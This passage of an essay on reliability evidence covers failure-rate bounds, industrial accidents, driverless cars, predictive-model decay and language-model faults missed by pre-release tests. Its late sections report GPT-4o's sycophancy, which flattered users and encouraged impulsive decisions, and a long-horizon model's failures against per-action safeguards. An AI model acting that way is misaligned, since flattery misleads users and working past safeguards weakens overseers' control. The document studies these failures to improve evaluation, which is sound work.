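Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a method for calculating such a bound when the tests differ from actual use. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) adjusts a program's bound according to how often each part of its code would run under a new pattern of use. For some programs, it derives a maximum failure rate that would hold under any pattern of use.

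When the system itself changes, engineers often argue that the new version must be at least as safe as the old one. But if they aren't certain of that, more good experience with the old version can lower their confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain how this happens. As an illustration, suppose that an engineer considers three possibilities:

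| Possibility | Old version fails | New version fails | Initial chance | After 10,000 safe trips by the old version | After 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | Once in a million trips | Once in a million trips | 85% | 94% | 46% |
| Both are poor | Once in 1,000 trips | Once in 1,000 trips | 10% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Only the old one is good | Never | Once in 1,000 trips | 5% | 6% | 54% |

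The first 10,000 safe trips nearly rule out the possibility that both versions are poor, so confidence in the new one rises. After 3 million safe trips, the old version seems too reliable to be a system that fails once in a million trips. The most likely explanation is that it never fails, and the engineer believed from the start that the new version would be worse in that case.

The problem disappears if the engineer has reason to think the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one is. Adding an independent emergency brake, for example, should help a good vehicle as well as a poor one. If the engineer is 95% sure of this at every level of the old version's safety, a long enough clean record with the old version supports confidence of at least about 95% in the new one before it has made any trips. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post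 Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extended the approach to systems that may have no faults at all.

### Injury rates at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon

A company can also have few accidents of one kind while facing a high risk of another. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, concluded in 2007 that managers had relied on the site's low rate of personal injuries, which gave them a false picture of the danger of fires and explosions. A separate panel under former US secretary of state James Baker found the same mistake across BP's American refineries.

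Most injuries at a refinery are falls, cuts and strains, which companies prevent with handrails, gloves and training. Preventing explosions depends on instruments, relief valves and well-maintained pipes and tanks. A refinery can improve at one kind of prevention while neglecting the other. At Texas City, flammable material escaped from the same vent stack in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and these were better evidence of the explosion risk than the injury rate was.

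The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, managers from both companies were aboard, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening oil and gas burst from the well, and the explosions and fire killed 11 people. A presidential commission reported in 2011 that the crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well wasn't properly sealed.

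Seven years without an injury gave managers little evidence about whether this well would hold. Even seven years without a blowout would have been weak evidence, because the exact version of the rule of three would have let them conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of a blowout was below 35%.

Injury rates are also a noisy measure of safety. Suppose a plant with 500 workers averages five recordable injuries a year, and its safety never changes. By chance alone, it will have two or fewer in about one year in eight, and eight or more in about one year in seven or eight. A company that gave the plant's manager a bonus for the first result and a reprimand for the second would be responding to luck. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell et al., 2020) analysed 17 years of company data, attributed 96–98% of the variation in recordable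 injury rates to chance, and found no clear link between these rates and deaths.

After Texas City, the oil industry paid more attention to leading indicators, such as small leaks, alarms and overdue inspections. There are good engineering reasons to expect these to be more relevant than injuries, but it is hard to prove that they predict major accidents. Suppose explosions happen once in 1,000 plant-years, and plants with overdue inspections have twice the risk of the others. A study of 500 plants, half of them with overdue inspections, would record about five explosions in ten years. Even if all five happened at plants with overdue inspections, that could be a coincidence, since it would happen about 3% of the time if the inspections made no difference. With double the risk, it would still happen only 13% of the time. Most such studies would therefore find no convincing link, even though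 one exists.

Small leaks are common enough to count, so researchers can at least find out what predicts leaks. To use leaks to predict explosions, they need to assume that the share of leaks that ignite stays about the same.

### Driverless cars

People in the United States die in road accidents at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives the answer:

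3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Strigini (2021) notes that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Evidence from other sources can reduce the number of miles needed. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for someone who was already 90% confident that the cars were about a hundred times safer than the target. We can check this roughly by supposing that the only other possibility is a car as dangerous as the average driver. The odds start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, or 95%. A very safe car is about 2.1 times as likely as an average one to go 69 million miles without a death, and 9 × 2.1 is about 19. But 90% confidence that the cars are so safe is a lot to assume beforehand, and most of the final 95% comes from that assumption.

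Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by September 2025. Over that distance, cars as dangerous as the average human driver would be involved in about 1.4 deaths on average, with a 25% chance of none, so the number of deaths is still weak evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are. Serious injuries provide better evidence because they are more common. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. The result applies to the cities and weather in which the cars drove, and is much weaker evidence about other conditions, such as snow.

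A system with a good average record can also have a serious weakness. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a school bus stopped for children. Waymo issued a recall that December to correct the software. Cars rarely encounter a stopped school bus, and passing one usually doesn't cause a crash, so even frequent mistakes of this kind have little effect on the crash rate. If one traffic situation in 10,000 involved a stopped bus and the car handled a tenth of those situations wrongly, its overall error rate would rise by only one in 100,000.

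One remedy is to estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of driving situation, as in *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles. The records then need enough detail to show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice unnecessarily and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell how many were needless stops and how many were missed dangers. They show that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can be dangerously optimistic.

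Some decisions are hard to judge even with a more detailed log. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad describe simulations that do this, but the answer depends on how the simulation represents other drivers.

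Separate estimates for each situation also need much more data, because the rule of three applies to each one on its own. If a fleet has encountered 30 stopped school buses without making a mistake, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 10%, even if it has driven 100 million miles.

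## Predictive models whose accuracy falls after deployment

A statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default, or which patients will fall ill, makes mistakes often enough that its builders can measure its accuracy quite precisely before anyone uses it. But they measure it on old cases, and the model is often less accurate on new ones.

### How builders produce a test score

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, such as "will default" or "will repay". To build one, a lender collects old loans with known outcomes, called labels. It might use 80% of them to train the model, adjusting it until its predictions fit the labels. The model then predicts the outcomes of the other 20%, and the share it gets right is its test score. The lender has to keep these loans out of training because a model can memorise the cases it learned from.

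Most builders of predictive models choose the test cases at random. If a lender does this, the test loans will have about the same mix of years, branches and borrowers as the loans used to build the model. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 test loans right. Its accuracy on all loans of that kind is probably between 88% and 92%. That range allows only for luck in the choice of test loans.

Mukundan and colleagues point out that when a dataset is split at random into training and test data, both parts can contain the same quirk, so a model that relies on it still scores well. For example, if a bank's staff filled in a borrower's occupation only after a missed payment, a model could learn that a blank field means a good loan. It would do very well on the test, but the field is blank for every new applicant, including those who will later miss payments.

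Builders can also hold out a whole block of data:

| Data held out for the test | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random cases | Accuracy on more cases from the same period, places and people |
| The latest year | Accuracy next year, if it differs from the past about as much as the latest year did |
| One hospital or region | Accuracy at a new site that differs from the others about as much |
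| Everything from certain users | Accuracy for people who contributed no training data |

Splits by hospital or by time are closer to real use, but they contain fewer independent trials than the number of cases suggests. A test on 30,000 patients at one held-out hospital measures accuracy precisely, but only for that hospital. A split by time tests the model only on changes that have already happened. If all of a lender's loans date from years of rising house prices, holding out the latest year tests the model on another year of rising prices.

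### Finding a position in a mine

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of split matters. They trained models to locate a person in a mine using a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, but ore veins distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place.

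Two people walked through an old German silver mine with three phones in a single bracket, so that all three recorded the same walk. The models had to choose among 95 classes, most of which were a stretch of gallery about 25 metres long combined with a walking direction. The researchers measured precision, which is how often a model was right when it named a particular class, averaged over all the classes. They trained 112 model designs under each of three splits:

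| Held out | Median precision | Typical overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random pieces of the recordings | 0.992 | – |
| One phone | 0.797 | 0.14 |
| One person, and the phone used | 0.532 | 0.41 |

(The last column is the median of the differences for each design, so it isn't the difference between the medians.)

Part of the reason is that the random split put overlapping windows in the training and test data. Each input was a window of up to 700 consecutive readings, or 14 seconds of walking. If a new window starts at every reading, neighbouring windows share 699 of their 700 readings, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training data. When Platte and colleagues started a window every 100 readings instead of every second reading, the random-split score fell by 0.256, though some of that fall came from having fewer windows to train on.

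The inflated scores also failed to identify the best model. Across all 112 designs, the ranking by random split correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with the rankings for a new phone and a new person. That correlation came entirely from 16 designs that failed every test, and among the other 96 it was about zero. Among the 83 that scored above 0.95 on the random split, it was −0.56 for a new phone and −0.65 for a new person, so the designs in this group with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on both.

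One cause was that some designs used the angle at which the person held the phone as well as the magnetic field. For designs that already had the full magnetic reading, adding the angle raised the random-split score and lowered the others. In a repeat of the experiment in a second mine, it raised the random-split score by 0.010 and lowered the score with a new phone by 0.202. The angle probably helped a model to recognise a particular recording, which is useful only if the test includes more of that recording.

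Thirty-four months after the first walks, one of the two people went back with a phone that had gone on sale since then. The researchers tested the old models without retraining them. Median precision fell from 0.66 to 0.19 for the best type of model trained without this person's data.

About half of that fall occurred because only part of the mine was still accessible, and the model couldn't score on the 53 classes that nobody could visit. On the other 42, precision was 0.42, about 18 times what guessing would give. Changes in the magnetic field could explain at most the remaining fall of 23 points, and other things probably contributed. The original markers had gone, so the researchers had to reconstruct their positions, and the new phone's sensor may have added errors.

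The precision of 0.42 also leaves out some mistakes, because it excludes the 18% of this type's predictions that named a place in the inaccessible part of the mine. For two other types, that share was over 40%, although one of them had a precision of 0.36 on the remaining places.

Holding out a phone or a person improved the estimate of accuracy but didn't make the models last longer. After 34 months, the same designs had a median precision of 0.33 when trained under the random split and 0.34 when trained under either of the other splits. These results come from two people in each mine and two walks in the later test, so they can't show how much accuracy would vary across many users. The large drop for a new person in the first mine also occurred in the second, where the best model's precision fell from 0.999 on the random split to 0.61.

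### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have had a similar experience with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported a ranking score of 76–83% for its sepsis prediction model, on the same scale as the scores for banking-crisis indicators, where a coin toss gets 50%. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alert for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it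 flagged had sepsis.

Different patients may explain some of the gap, but the two tests also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated it to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so its measured accuracy could partly reflect the doctors' own diagnoses. No split of Epic's data would have revealed this, because the labels had the same problem throughout.

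Later studies elsewhere found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of them and got 65%, with large differences between hospitals. But outside validation doesn't always find a large drop in accuracy. For an Epic model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, Epic had reported 73%, and the same review got 70% from five outside studies combined.

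Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. This time the results were in line with Epic's own figure of 83–86%, or better:

| Health system | Ranking score | Risk score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
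|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 65–84%. The improvement could come from a better model or from the local adjustment. The two effects can't be separated in this study because all four systems had adjusted the model.

A hospital can't copy another's alert level, even if the model has a good ranking score. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Doctors were already receiving the new alerts during the study, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the tests and drugs that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.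 That would make the model look more accurate than it is, although the rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals introduced the model.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a score of 86% for the second version when it treated each hospital stay as one case, but 62% when it counted every prediction separately. By the second count, roughly 24 of every 25 alerts were false. That count matters more to nurses because they have to respond to each alert.

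### How models age

A model can also become less accurate while it stays in the same place. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked at how common this is. They used 32 sets of data, on hospital waiting times, flight delays, weather and share prices, and four standard kinds of model. They simulated thousands of deployments by picking a random date, training a model on the year before it, and testing the model on data from some days or months later. For each test they calculated

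relative error = error at the model's current age ÷ error just after training

A value of 2 means the model's average squared error has doubled. The researchers left out data with sudden jumps and models that were poor to begin with. Even so, accuracy declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data. That figure includes slow declines as well as severe ones, so it isn't the share of models that became useless.

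The pattern of decline varied. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. For some models, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, which a monthly average could easily hide. A year of good results was therefore weak evidence that a model would perform well the next year, even without any obvious change in the data.

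Other kinds of models have declined more smoothly. *Dyport*, a benchmark for models that generate biomedical hypotheses, tested models trained on data up to 2015 against each year from 2016 to 2022, and all of them gradually got worse. Owners can deal with a steady decline by retraining on a schedule, but to catch a sudden one they have to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, which often arrive late.

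### Loan outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether a borrower will default within a year. If the model becomes less accurate for loans made from March 2026, the bank won't have complete results for the first of those loans until March 2027, when it will have been relying on the weakened model for a year. This wait for outcomes is called label delay. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples, such as card fraud that is discovered only when a customer disputes a charge.

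Testing a model on only the outcomes that have arrived so far can be misleading. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 three-year loans, and 100 of them will eventually default. After a year, 30 have defaulted, borrowers have repaid 70 early, and 900 are still running. The default rate among the finished loans is 30%, three times the eventual rate of 10%, so a test on those loans would include too high a share of defaults. Leest and colleagues had this problem because their records from the online lender LendingClub included only finished loans. They left the most recent loans out of their tests to reduce the distortion.

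### Loan outcomes that nobody sees

If a bank rejects a loan applicant, it can't find out whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because decisions based on the model determine which outcomes the bank sees.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the model approves 800 and rejects 200. Of those approved, 40 default. Here are two of the possibilities for the others:

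| | Approved applicants who default | Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | Share of all defaulters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works well | 40 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 67% |
| The model is useless | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 20% |

In the second row, the bank would have done equally well by rejecting one applicant in five at random. But its records show the same 800 loans and 5% default rate in both cases. The bank can tell only that between 4% and 24% of all applicants would default, depending on how many of the rejected ones would. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an institution in this position should ask whether its decision would still be justified at every point in the range.

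Retraining on approved loans can also make a model dangerous, for the same reason that a model fitted to a careful subprime lender's loans failed when applied to a careless lender's. Suppose a loan officer has approved low-scoring applicants only if they had large savings, and the bank's data don't record savings. The retrained model will learn that low-scoring applicants are safe and will approve those the officer would have turned away.

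The most reliable remedy is to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject. With 100 such loans, the bank in the table would see about 40 defaults if the model works well and about 5 if it is useless, so it could easily tell the difference. If the model works well and each default costs $5,000, the bank would lose about $200,000, less the interest from the other 60 borrowers. A bank can sometimes instead learn how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but that leaves out the people whom every lender rejected.

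### Checking for changes in the inputs

Many companies monitor a model's inputs, which are available immediately, while they wait for outcomes. A bank can compare this month's applicants with those in its training data, and investigate if their incomes or ages differ by more than chance would explain.

Such a check can't detect pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs don't. Suppose the bank lends to the same mix of people in two years, but a new tax hurts the self-employed:

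| | Loans in each year | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 2% | 2% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 5% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 2.6% | 7.6% |

The input check uses only the number of loans of each type, which is the same in both years, so it raises no alarm even though defaults nearly triple. A more sensitive test of those numbers wouldn't help, because they are identical.

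Input checks also raise alarms about harmless changes. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years while their data drifted, and concluded that the timing of retraining shouldn't depend on drift alone. Leest and colleagues built an example in which a model predicted which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service, and introduced several faults into its data. In one week a large share of customer profiles failed to load, but repairing this would hardly have improved the model. A fault in how the system recorded payment types did more damage. Input checks are still a quick way to find broken data, but the size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

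### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A common way to estimate current accuracy is importance weighting. The bank takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

estimated accuracy = Σ (new share of each kind of case) × (old accuracy on that kind)

Suppose a lending model was right for 95% of employees and 80% of the self-employed, who were 20% of borrowers. Its overall accuracy was 92%. If half the borrowers are now self-employed, weighting the two accuracies by the new mix gives an estimate of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%. This estimate is correct if only the mix of borrowers has changed, which is called covariate shift. But if a new tax has also reduced the model's accuracy on the self-employed to 60%, its overall accuracy is now 77.5%, and the estimate is ten percentage points too high.

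Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, and its probabilities have been accurate in the past, it should be right about 90% of the time. This fails under concept shift too, because the model calculates its confidence from the same inputs as before.

Estimating a model's accuracy after deployment requires either some new outcomes or an assumption about how outcomes have changed. Suppose two banks have the same model, the same old data and identical new applicants, but the self-employed default at the old rate at one bank and at six times that rate at the other. Any method that uses only the model, the old data and the new inputs must give both banks the same estimate of accuracy, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

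A wrong assumption can make an estimate worse than having none. Leest and colleagues showed this with the streaming service, where a fall in recorded listening can have two causes. Users may really be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or the system may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their plans haven't changed. The researchers compared importance weighting with optimal transport, a method that assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table gives each method's average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departing users caught with the share of warnings that were correct:

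| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, doing nothing was better than either.

### Testing a model against the changes seen in use

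Leest and colleagues propose identifying what has changed and reproducing it in old data whose outcomes are known. For example, if the system's logs show that 30% of listening records failed to match this week, the engineers delete that share from the old data and fill in zeros, as the live system does. They then weight the old users to match the current mix, using only information that the fault didn't affect, such as age and country. They run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. They can also repeat the test with one fault repaired to estimate whether that repair is worth making.

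In experiments with missing data, this reduced the average error in the subscription model's estimated F1 score from 0.112, when the researchers assumed no change, to 0.068. Importance weighting alone reduced it to 0.099. For models that predicted loan defaults, the error in estimated accuracy fell from 6.7 percentage points to 1.5, but the error in estimated F1 score rose slightly, from 0.029 to 0.034.

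Those results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, knew exactly what they were. When they gave the method only some of the faults, its errors grew, but on average it still did better than assuming no change.

The method also assumes that current users will behave like earlier users with the same characteristics. In a 12-week simulation, it missed a sharp drop in the subscription model's performance in the eighth week, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. The labels that revealed the drop took 37 days to arrive, which is slow for a streaming service but much less time than a bank would need to learn how its loans turned out.

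### Whether the best model stays the best

A company choosing between two models may only need to know which will be more accurate in use, and there is good evidence that this is often the one that was more accurate in testing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found a similarly close relation between accuracy on the original and new data for several larger changes, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

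The sepsis models fit this pattern. Epic's own figures were higher for the second version than for the first. The second version also did better at all four health systems, although the scores varied considerably between systems.

But Miller and colleagues also found that the relation was much weaker for images of tissue from a new hospital and for some kinds of artificial blurring and noise. In the mine it was absent or reversed. One likely reason is that most of the designs scored close to 1 on the random split, so their scores barely differed. Another is that only some designs used the phone's angle, which raised scores on old recordings but lowered them on new ones. Test rankings are more trustworthy when the models rely on much the same information and none is near a perfect score.

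A harder split may still give a useful ranking when a random one doesn't. In the mine, designs that performed well with a new phone usually performed well with a new person. The correlation was 0.82 even after the researchers removed the designs that had failed everywhere. Part of that agreement arises because the test with a new person also used a phone that was missing from the training data.

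## Language models that passed their tests and then misbehaved in use

Many tasks people give a language model have no single right answer, so one accuracy figure cannot measure how good the model is. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore run many evaluations before releasing a model. Some test skills such as mathematics and coding, and others test for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Both companies have published accounts of faults that their evaluations missed. Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own tests.

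The faults had different causes. Sometimes nobody had measured the quality that went wrong. Sometimes the company had changed the software around the model, or had given the model longer tasks and more freedom than it had in the tests.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

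| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Didn't block the release |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model came across | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
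| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the good figures despite the unease of a few testers. The injury rate at Texas City had a similar weakness, because it accurately measured a different danger from the one that mattered.

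The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. During part of a model's training, the developer scores its answers and adjusts it to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in the test too, whether its answers have become more useful or only more flattering. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score had helped weaken the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

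In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users rate an answer right after reading it, so the rating doesn't reflect any harm that comes later, when they act on bad advice.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its work. Agreeing too readily with a furious person's plan to quit their job may do far more harm than agreeing with their opinion of a film.

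OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good. Before launching a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance that change with the model's answers. OpenAI explains that some problems may appear only over a long exchange, so a test of single replies would miss them.

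### Goblins in later OpenAI models

A much less serious fault lasted far longer. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no evaluation score fell and no training measure jumped. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but it was still too rare to alarm anyone.

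The habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making them about 78 times as common in its responses as in others. OpenAI had trained the personality with a score that favoured playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the researchers checked, answers to the same problem tended to score higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI used model-written answers as training data.

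OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5 on data that contained many mentions of goblins. This time employees knew which word to look for, and they noticed it as soon as they started testing the model for coding. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

### Changes to the software around Claude

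A company can also make a model's answers worse without changing the model. Other software decides which server handles a request, selects each word from the model's probabilities and adds instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more from spring 2026, in products that include its coding tool, Claude Code. The dates were:

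| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious coding errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
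| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write less reduced coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In 2025 Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and measures of performance. Engineers also tried the system themselves and released changes to a small group first. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. On 12 September Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, that it had found the causes.

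The routing fault might not have moved a test score at first, because it affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. If a misrouted question had a 30% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%, the model's overall score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would have needed nearly 80,000 test questions, even if it had known the earlier score exactly. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared requests among servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. On the same assumptions, the score would have fallen by 8 points, and about 200 questions would have been enough to detect it.

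Even a large test would have missed the fault if its questions hadn't passed through the same routing as users' requests. In response, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

A fault in a small share of requests can also affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Other users noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The two faults that began in late August made the pattern even harder to identify.

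An earlier workaround had hidden one of those two faults. In December 2024 engineers found that Claude's most probable next word sometimes dropped out, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. This fault occurred only with certain models and request batch sizes, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The eight months without the problem had been evidence only that the workaround was effective.

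Anthropic gave two more reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer in a test could still be right, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which problems had occurred.

The faults of 2026 got past different checks. Before reducing Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, Anthropic had found that the change would slightly lower quality on most tasks and make waiting times much shorter. It expected users to welcome the trade, but many didn't. The tests had measured the right things, but the company misjudged how much each mattered to its customers.

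Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning because of a change meant to save users money. If someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared it again at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. The fault arose only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) notes that staff were also using versions of the product that differed from the public one.

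The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. Complaints later led Anthropic to run a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

Outsiders also have some evidence about these faults. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing more than 230,000 tool uses, and found a shift in how Claude worked. Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the causes in both 2025 and 2026. The more sensitive evaluations it promised in 2025 didn't prevent the 2026 faults, which arose in another layer of software. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on a broad set of evaluations and to release risky changes gradually.

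### Longer tasks with more freedom

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when the company's staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods, it failed in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The same model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

OpenAI doesn't list those evaluations or give their results, but it says it intended them for models that worked for shorter periods. Many of the usual safeguards checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. This was reasonable for earlier models, which typically stopped at a barrier and went back to the user.

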